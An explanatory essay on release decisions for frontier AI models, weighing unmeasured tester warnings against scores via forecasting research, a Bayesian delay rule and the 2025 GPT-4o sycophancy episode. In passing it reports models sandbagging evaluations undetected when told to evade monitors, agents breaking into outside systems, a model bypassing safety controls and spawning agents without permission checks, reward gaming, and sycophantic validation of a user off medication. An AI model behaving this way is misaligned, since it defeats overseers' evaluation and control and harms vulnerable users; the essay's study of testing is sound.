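# Unquantified safety judgement and the decision to stop an AI release

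## How a release is decided and where judgement enters

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each new model before releasing it to customers. Some tests produce scores. In others, experienced people work with the model at length and form a view of it. Executives then use both the scores and these views to decide whether to release the model. Sometimes a model does well on every scored test, but an expert thinks it is unsafe and has no figure to support that view. The expert's view is an unquantified judgement, meaning an assessment of whether a model is safe enough that is not based on a score, a rate or a preset threshold.

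A release makes a model available outside the company, to everyone or to selected customers. Before a release, and sometimes instead of one, the company deploys the model internally, for use by its own staff and systems. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, distinguishes two forms of release in *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. With open access, anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). With restricted access, customers can use the model only through a service that the developer controls. The stakes of the decision depend on the form of release, because a developer can withdraw a model from its own service but cannot recall weights that other people have copied.

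Releases can also come in stages. The baseline practices in Partnership on AI (2024) include trying the most advanced models in limited, experimental settings before considering a full launch. "Stopping" a release may therefore mean cancelling it, postponing it, adding safeguards or narrowing the group of customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, announced that the company would soon release its model GPT-6 Astra but would at first open the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers.

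### The steps and what each one yields

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed new models for ChatGPT. Other developers use much the same steps, in different orders and under different names.

An offline evaluation tests a model on a fixed set of tasks or prompts before the model reaches users. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the company treated the results as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. The result is a number that staff can compare with the previous model's.

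Safety evaluations often use the same methods with a threshold added, so the result is a pass or a fail. Some are launch-blocking, which means that under the company's own process a bad result prevents the release until someone resolves it. The company chooses which evaluations have this status. In May 2025 OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. The company also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but mainly to track progress, and a poor result did not by itself block a launch. By September 2026 it had also added a blocking evaluation for alignment (roughly, whether the model does what its developers and users intend) before internal deployment, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra.

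Developers run additional tests on the most capable models for severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They compare the results with the thresholds in their safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A finding that the model does not reach a given danger threshold is called a rule-out, and it allows the release to go ahead.

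Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the model misbehave, or to find out how much it would help someone who meant harm. It yields a list of failures and, often, ratings by the people who took part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on tests, risks and safeguards published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (two configurations of one model), describes how experts rated the model's help with catastrophic biological and chemical scenarios. The scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the sort a world-leading expert could give). The biology experts gave a median of 2. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The ratings are opinions on a shared scale, and in chemistry they differed widely. A reader who sees only the median could mistake it for a measurement.

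Hands-on testing produces an opinion that isn't scored on a scale. OpenAI's staff call it a "vibe check". Experienced model designers, who know the company's written description of how its models should behave, spend significant time with each new model and judge whether it responds in a helpful and respectful way. OpenAI acknowledges that this involves taste, and says the purpose is to catch what automated tests and user trials might miss.

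After the safety checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others the old one, and compares their reactions. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The result is again a number, but it measures what a small group of users liked.

Developers also bring in outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. It ran three tests of its own but drew mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR gave its assessment in words. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects of several weeks, and added that it had not checked whether Anthropic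 had met any threshold in its own policies. Outside evaluators can also be embedded, which means they work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November 2026 for a law requiring embedded evaluators, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

All of this feeds into the go or no-go decision, which may be made in one meeting or through a chain of approvals. Testers present their findings, and safety staff interpret them. Product heads are responsible for the launch date and for what customers want. Executives make the decision, though the board of directors can in principle overrule them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that specialist teams wrote a report on dangerous capabilities, an internal team of critics reviewed it, and the chief executive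 and the Responsible Scaling Officer determined which safety standard applied.

A release decision is a yes, a no or a yes with conditions, whatever mix of numbers and opinions went into it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Her words would fit equally well with a failed test, mixed results that staff read pessimistically, or a group of researchers who did not trust the model.

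### Three kinds of judgement

People in these disputes use "judgement" for several things that call for different treatment.

Sometimes a judgement is unquantified in the strict sense that no measurement supports it. In April 2025 some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that an update to the model GPT-4o "felt" slightly off, although the offline evaluations and the A/B test looked good. Nobody had run a test for what bothered them.

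Deciding what a measurement means takes a different kind of judgement. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell within the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and the campaign's targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but another reader could have taken the same score as a warning, and the score alone doesn't show which reading is right. Reassuring scores need interpretation too. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, they found that it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Even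 so, if a model can underperform undetected, a low score on a dangerous skill is weaker evidence that the model lacks that skill.

Choosing a threshold also takes judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress through the automation of AI research. When the company assessed Mythos 5.1, it looked for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and did not find one. One can measure the pace of research, with difficulty, but no experiment shows that danger begins at a factor of two rather than one and a half. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object that companies largely define such thresholds themselves and then decide alone whether a model has crossed them. They want governments, academics and civil society to take part in both decisions, and safety margins wide enough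 to allow for uncertainty.

The distinction matters when people disagree. Two people who read a score differently can design a better test and run it. People can argue about how much risk is acceptable months before a model exists, when no launch date is at stake. A tester whose unease has no measurement behind it has the hardest position to defend in a meeting, and building a test for that concern may take longer than the time left before launch. Real cases mix these kinds of disagreement, and an argument that starts over a score often ends over acceptable risk.

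### Why a hazard may have no metric

An obvious reply to that tester is that someone should have measured the thing. Often nobody could have done so in time.

The behaviour may be so new that no test measures it yet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Because of the break-in, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test and added decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assignment. OpenAI reports that the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Before July, a person worried about such behaviour would have had no comparable figure to cite.

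The harm may develop slowly, as with emotional reliance, in which users come to lean on a chatbot for support. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that it was researching this problem but that none of the work was yet part of its launch process. Even a good test would be limited by the time available before launch. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long outside evaluators had before several launches, including three weeks for METR with GPT-5 and eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio with GPT-5.5. A dependence that builds over months of conversation will not appear in a trial of that length. Testers can look for early signs, such as a model that encourages users to confide only in it, but predicting the eventual harm from those signs also requires judgement.

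While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5.1 internally, monitoring caught it working around safety controls and, in a few cases, starting further agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic puts these events at fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, or fewer than one in 10,000. If a behaviour occurs in exactly one response in 10,000, independently each time, a test of 1,000 responses will miss it about 90% of the time, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a thousand times is roughly 0.90. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, testers need about 30,000 responses, and they need to recognise it when it appears. A service that produces ten million responses a day would show the behaviour about a thousand times daily. An expert who sees it once in a week of hands-on work knows that it happens but can't reliably estimate how often.

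Finally, a test may no longer distinguish between models because their scores have reached the top and cannot show further gains. Developers call such a test saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress in hacking. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a replacement from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. It also asked experts to assess what the model could do against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI used both the benchmarks and the expert work to conclude that Astra had reached the highest danger level in its framework.

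Opus 4.6 had also reached most of the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out the automated research threshold. That threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Because the benchmarks could no longer rule this out, Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that the model could fully replace such a researcher with existing or upcoming tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. The sample was small, and everyone in it worked for the company whose model was under review. Anthropic called the assessment difficult and subjective. It released the model and prepared a separate report on sabotage risk so as not to depend on the assessment alone.

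### Whether it deserves to stop a release, and whether it can

Unquantified judgement already helps to clear models for release. The dispute is about using it to stop a release when an expert is uneasy despite good results and a launch date has been set.

One half of that question is whether such a warning should stop a release. The answer depends on how often experts are right when they cannot explain why, whether their unease reflects information that the tests miss, and how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed hazard.

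The other half of the question is whether the warning can stop a release in a working company. That depends only partly on the expert's accuracy. It also depends heavily on the burden of proof, the written or unwritten rule about whether those who want to launch or those who object must make their case, and on who holds formal authority (the right under the rules to make the decision) and real authority (effective control over it). Both kinds of authority may belong to an executive who has barely used the model rather than to a tester with an excellent record.

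## How far an unmeasured expert warning can be trusted

A tester who objects to a release but has no measurement to support the objection is predicting that the model will cause harm the tests did not reveal. Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with statistical ones since the 1950s, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, and the statistical predictions have usually been at least as accurate. Psychologists have also identified the conditions under which an expert's hunch deserves trust, and AI testers meet them only in part.

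### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical models predicted outcomes such as academic success, recidivism and violence. Kahneman and Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the models were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl attributed some of the gap to clinicians' tendency to forget the base rate (how often an outcome occurs) when absorbed in one patient's story.

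Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled the studies that had accumulated since. They compared "clinical" prediction, in which a person weighs the evidence informally, with "mechanical" prediction, which uses an equation or a fixed rule. The mechanical method was about 10% more accurate on average. Of the 136 studies, 63 favoured it, 65 showed no difference and 8 favoured the clinicians. Because a formula usually costs less than a clinician, the studies that showed no difference also support using the formula.

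Expert judgements go wrong partly because experts are inconsistent. In 1970 L. R. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted an equation to each clinician's answers, to imitate how that clinician weighted the scores, and tested both on new cases. The equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weighting every time, which clinicians often fail to do.

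A release dispute is closer to an override, because the scores are good and somebody wants to act against them. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied overrides at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service work, something like data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms had introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but did not have to follow it. Introducing the test made new workers stay just over 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, the first weeks of which were paid training.

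The economists counted an exception whenever a manager passed over a green applicant for a yellow one, or a yellow or green applicant for a red one. They compared managers at the same location with similar applicants. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with workers staying in the job for 6% to 7% less time. At firms that also recorded output per hour, exceptions brought no detectable gain that might have made up for the shorter stays. If managers had made exceptions only when they noticed something the test missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

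Researchers can't observe how a rejected applicant would have performed, which is a problem for any study of this kind. Hoffman and colleagues partly got round it by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over but the firm hired in a later month. Those passed over for a red applicant stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicant did. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The study was not an experiment, and it has no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. The economists also caution that a manager's private impressions may be more useful in skilled and complex work.

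### What the formula has to predict

Taken at face value, these results tell an executive to trust the scores and ignore the uneasy tester. But the hiring test had an advantage that few release evaluations share. Its maker had matched applicants' answers with their later performance and used the questions that predicted it best. Kahneman and Klein list what anyone needs before replacing judgement with an algorithm:

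- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- a reliable, measurable outcome
- a body of similar cases
- benefits that justify the cost of building it
- a low chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete

A developer about to release a new model has few similar past cases, no agreed measure of serious harm, and a product that changes every few months. So in most disputes over an unmeasured hazard, there is no formula that could replace the tester's judgement of the hazard, and the available scores measure other things.

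Even tests aimed at a particular behaviour can predict it badly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's standard evaluations, which included prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, with a simulation of deployment. In the simulation, the new model wrote the next reply in a representative sample of past conversations, with identifying details removed. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the standard evaluations predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. The simulation was right 92% of the time on the comparable cases.

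The simulation had failures too. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", a new way for a model to game its training rewards, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The closest thing to Meehl's comparison in AI safety uses AI models as the judges. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to predict whether training another model on a given dataset would make it more prone to failures such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. The best model that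 answered directly scored 0.653, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Chen and colleagues then split the task. One AI model read the training data and wrote a report, which a reader used to rate how strongly and how broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple equation combined these ratings with the base rate for that failure and the target model's existing tendency towards it. This scored 0.801. Some of the gain may come from better reading, since the direct forecasters saw 100 examples and the report's author could search all 1,000. Still, the ratings were judgements, and the equation only weighed them with the other inputs. If human testers are similar, a company would do best to ask them for their impressions and use a formula to weigh those against base rates. That is a guess about people based on a study of AI models, and the researchers measured failures with multiple-choice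 questions rather than in real use.

### When intuition is reliable

Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had spent his studying people such as fire commanders, who make good decisions quickly without comparing options. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed.

One case they discuss closely resembles the tester's position. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not say how, so their warnings were unquantified judgements, though good ones. Researchers interviewed the nurses about particular incidents and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in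 adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training course.

Kahneman and Klein explain expert intuition as recognition. The expert matches something in the situation to a pattern in memory, often without knowing which feature prompted the match. This works only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and if the expert can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses and fire commanders work under both conditions, but even clever stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not.

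An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for either condition. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt certain when making them. People tend to feel confident when the evidence forms a coherent story, and a few weak, overlapping pieces of evidence can form a very coherent one. An executive therefore learns little from how certain a tester sounds, and should ask instead what that tester has had the chance to learn.

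### AI testers against these conditions

AI models behave consistently from one version to the next in some respects. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many of the 20 categories they tracked. Someone who has spent months with several models from one family can therefore learn stable patterns, and might well notice when a new model departs from them.

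The regularity is weakest for abilities and failures that no earlier model had, which is where a warning would be most valuable. People who know the field well have often misjudged how fast it would change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a mid-2022 survey in which machine-learning experts expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay. ChatGPT was released a few months later. Those forecasts are old and concern capabilities rather than failures, so they are little direct evidence about testers, but they suggest that experience with one generation of models can go out of date quickly.

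Testers also get quick feedback on some judgements and slow or no feedback on others. A tester who suspects that a model flatters its users can try twenty more conversations and find out within the hour. The tester may not learn for a year, if ever, whether the flattery harms anyone, and any harm will be mixed up with every other influence on those users' lives. Testers also get little feedback before release on failures too rare for a small test to catch. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, and project from the riskiest prompts to a much larger number of requests. The projections held for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the test. A tester could use an odd finding as the starting point for such an estimate.

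A company's response to a warning can also distort the feedback that experts learn from. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for settings where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is a physician who predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true. With AI releases, the response can instead make a correct warning look wrong. If engineers fix the model after a tester's warning and no harm follows, the tester can look like an alarmist.

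How much trust a warning deserves depends on its content. Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their work and not others, and that neither they nor onlookers can easily tell which are which. They count the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. A tester who has used the last four models gives a warning of this sort by saying, "This model behaves unlike the last four, and I don't know why." "This model will cause a disaster within a year" is a long-range forecast, which the same tester has had almost no opportunity to learn how to make. The first warning is vaguer but more credible. Colleagues can also act on it by going through particular conversations with the tester, as the researchers did with the nurses, and looking for a cue that they can turn into a test.

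### When a warning justifies a delay

An unreliable warning can still be worth acting on if the possible harm is large enough. How large the harm must be depends on how often the tester is right and how often they raise a false alarm.

Let p be the probability, before anyone warns, that a release will cause serious harm. Let h be the hit rate, the share of harmful releases that the tester would warn about, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless releases that the tester would also warn about. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of serious harm after a warning:

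q = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The top of the fraction counts the warnings that precede real harm, and the bottom counts all warnings. Delay also has to accomplish something. If it would avert a share a of the harm, the loss would be L and the delay costs C, then delay is worth it when

q × a × L > C

or, put another way, when q exceeds C / (a × L).

In this invented example, 2% of releases like this one cause serious harm, and the tester would catch 60% of those. A harmful release would cause a loss of $1 billion, and a delay costing $50 million would avert 80% of it. The bar for delaying is therefore a probability of serious harm of 50 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 6.25%. The table shows results for two such testers over 1,000 releases, of which 20 are harmful and 980 harmless. The testers differ only in how often they raise a false alarm.

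| Invented example, 1,000 releases | False-alarm rate 10% | False-alarm rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings before harmful releases | 12 | 12 |
| Warnings before harmless releases | 98 | 294 |
| Probability of serious harm after a warning | 10.9% | 3.9% |
| Average loss that a delay averts | $87 million | $31 million |
| Cost of the delay | $50 million | $50 million |

Only the first tester's warning justifies the delay, yet about nine in ten of that tester's warnings are wrong. A manager who remembers the last eight as false alarms may conclude that the tester is useless, even though the company is right to delay each time. If the false-alarm rate is above about 18% and the other numbers stay the same, the company should release despite the warning.

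The other inputs can matter as much. If the loss were $1.6 billion instead of $1 billion, the second tester's warning would also be enough to justify a delay. At $10 billion, the bar falls to about 0.6%, below the 2% probability that applied before any tester objected, so the company should delay even without a warning. The bar also depends on the share of harm averted, which is easy to overlook. If nobody investigates or fixes anything during the delay, it might avert only 20% of the harm. The bar would then rise to 25%, and neither warning would be enough. The rule also leaves out a benefit of delay, since staff may use the time to find out whether the tester was right.

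If two testers of the second kind both warn and their errors are independent, the probability of harm rises to 7.5% and delay is justified. If one has persuaded the other, the probability stays near 3.9%. Structured methods of eliciting expert opinion collect estimates separately for this reason.

Good test results enter the calculation in the same way as warnings. Their effect depends on how much more often a harmless model would get them than a harmful one. Suppose that 95% of models do well in a user-preference trial whether or not they have the hazard that worries the tester. Multiplying both parts of the fraction by 0.95 changes nothing, so the probability after the first tester's warning remains 10.9%, even if the model gets ten excellent scores on such trials. OpenAI's GPT-4o testers were in roughly this position.

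A test result that tracks the hazard should change the estimate, sometimes by a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a test for the hazard were right 54% of the time, like the standard evaluations that Williams and colleagues examined, and were equally accurate for harmful and harmless models. A reassuring result would lower the first tester's estimate only from 10.9% to 9.4%, and the company should still delay. If the test were right 92% of the time, as in their simulation, a reassuring result would lower the estimate to about 1%, and the company should release over the tester's objection. Someone who wants to overrule a warning with a score therefore has to show that the score would probably have been worse if the tester were right.

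### What a company would have to record

All of this depends on h and f, and Chen and Williams and their colleagues did not measure either one for human testers. A company that kept the right records could estimate both for its own staff.

Every tester would have to record a view before every release, including the releases that worry nobody. A file of warnings alone would show how often warnings came true, which is a direct estimate of q for releases like those in the file. But it would leave out how many harmful releases got no warning and how many harmless ones the tester rightly let pass. Without those counts a company cannot work out h or f, which it needs to judge a warning about a model that is riskier or safer than its predecessors.

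A useful entry in a record of testers' warnings names a specific behaviour or harm, gives a probability and a date by which the problem should appear, and includes the conversations that prompted the concern. Testers should make their entries before they see the scores or each other's opinions. Otherwise the record will partly measure how well the scores predict harm, or how persuasive one colleague is.

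The company also has to decide beforehand what will count as the warning coming true. Williams and colleagues, for example, fixed their forecasts and grading instructions before looking at data from the released model, then applied the same instructions to real conversations. The forecasts did include one change to the method made after the release, so they were not completely separate from it. If testers give probabilities, the company can use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A fairer comparison is the score from always giving the base rate. In Chen and colleagues' study, about 22% of cases turned out badly, so a forecaster who said 22% every time would have scored about 0.17. Their combined method scored 0.134.

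The record must include what the company did about each warning. When engineers change a model or executives hold it back, the original version is never released and the warning stays unresolved. Hoffman and colleagues learned from applicants who were passed over but hired later, and a developer could do something similar by keeping a copy of the unmodified model and running it through a simulated deployment. This would show whether the model had the behaviour described in the warning, but not what harm it would have caused.

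Serious harm is too rare to measure a tester's hit rate. If 2% of releases cause it, a company would see one case in 50 releases on average, which is almost no evidence. Data on milder outcomes, such as whether a given type of misbehaviour becomes markedly more common, accumulate much faster. Williams and colleagues had 60 pairs of forecast and result from three releases. With 40 cases in which nothing went wrong, the standard error is about 5 percentage points on a false-alarm rate of 10% and about 7 on a rate of 30%, so a company could begin to tell the two testers in the example apart. In practice it would need somewhat more cases, because results from the same release are not independent.

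An expert who has judged mild failures well may not judge grave ones as well. Someone who is good at spotting when a model lies about using its tools may have no special insight into whether it would help to build a weapon. For the worst hazards, a company would have to start with the expert's error rates on less serious ones, then vary those rates to see whether the decision changes.

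## Why good test results outweigh a tester's doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' unease about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, should outweigh good test results. The company released the update, withdrew it within days and published a detailed account of the mistake on 2 May.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI makes such updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights shape how the model behaves. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial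 on its own, but according to the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' clicks can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also made the model more sycophantic.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the testing from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

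The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand. One member told the reporters that it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users in the trial had responded well.

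The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected users' accounts of the model's answers. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user "for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

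OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said its testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other tests.

### How much the testers had said

According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. This account doesn't quite support the conclusion that the testers saw the danger and the executives ignored them. An executive who heard only that the tone felt off could reasonably have treated this as a matter of taste, on which the opinions of users in the trial deserved weight.

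The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a more specific warning, and three of them said that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached whoever wrote up the test results. The difference matters because a named fault is much easier to check than a feeling. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public datasets for testing it. OpenAI had instructed its models in written guidance not to be sycophantic and was developing tests for it, but its launch process included none. Sycophancy therefore went unmeasured mainly because OpenAI had not yet made measuring it a condition of launch.

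The A/B test could hardly have filled the gap, because it measured users' approval, which training had already rewarded. A more flattering model might well do better in both training and the test, so the good result may even have slightly supported the testers' concern.

Users' daily return was also an ambiguous sign. In the autumn of 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely or unwell people may use it more. But the finding was a reason to ask why users were returning to HH before treating their return as a success.

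### OpenAI's promise and what followed

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests and similar metrics look good. It said it would formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early.

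A sycophancy evaluation helps only with sycophancy. The commitment on qualitative signals is the one that would protect users from the next fault nobody has measured, but it is also the vaguest. It doesn't specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who weighs their objections against the metrics.

Outsiders have found little evidence that OpenAI either kept or broke this promise. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It was still asking who had authorised the April release. Neither Georgetown Law nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a launch that OpenAI stopped on its testers' judgement alone. That is weak evidence that there was none, because the public seldom hears when a company quietly reworks an update. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but its public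 explanation doesn't make clear whether it did so because of a test result or someone's judgement.

OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March that staff called GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT annoying in this way. The company accepted this known fault in behaviour because it did not want to lose measurable gains in mathematics, science and coding, even though it promised that same week to take such faults more seriously. It was acting in a hurry, and GG was at least an improvement on HH.

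Reports of harm to ChatGPT users go well beyond the April update. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of the harm reported through the spring and summer. A count of cases also doesn't show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Any population of 800 million would include many people with such symptoms, but the figure indicates how many vulnerable users a flattering model could reach.

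GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, and Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had thus acted on the problem once it was visible. In October, however, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

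### Numbers are easier to compare

Psychological research suggests that decision-makers may lean towards the measured side of such a choice even when nobody pressures them. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants, fixing the design and analysis before collecting the data.

Participants usually chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly chose which attribute to show as a number and which to show in words or pictures. In one experiment, participants chose between a cheap hotel with three stars out of five and an expensive one with five. When the rating was a number and the price a row of cash symbols, 51.6% chose the five-star hotel. When the price was a number and the rating a row of stars, 33.0% did. The researchers call this tendency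 to give more weight to numbers "quantification fixation".

The table gives results from five of the experiments. The effect size h measures the difference between two percentages. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Decision | Participants | Chose the option when its stronger attribute was the number | Chose the same option when its weaker attribute was the number | Effect size h |
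|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% | 0.38 |
| Summer intern | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% | 0.36 |
| Conference site | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% | 0.38 |
| Worker for a paid task | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% | 0.25 |
| Charity, national US sample | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% | 0.62 |

A further experiment, with 2,000 people, comes closest to a launch meeting. Participants had to promote one of two software engineers, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay. The instructions defined the verbal terms, so "almost certain" meant 95%. When both likelihoods were in numbers, 27.9% chose the engineer more likely to advance, and when both were in words, 32.7% did, a difference that could be due to chance. The share rose to 44.2% when only the likelihood of advancement was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the likelihood of staying was. Although everyone had the same facts, mixing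 the formats shifted choices toward the engineer who was stronger on the attribute given as a number.

People also favoured a number when it was the worse guide. In the paid task, participants hired a worker and earned money for each trivia question the worker answered correctly. They saw each candidate's scores in a maths game and an angle-judging game. The maths score predicted trivia performance better, but when only the angles score was shown as a number, participants favoured it and earned 6% less.

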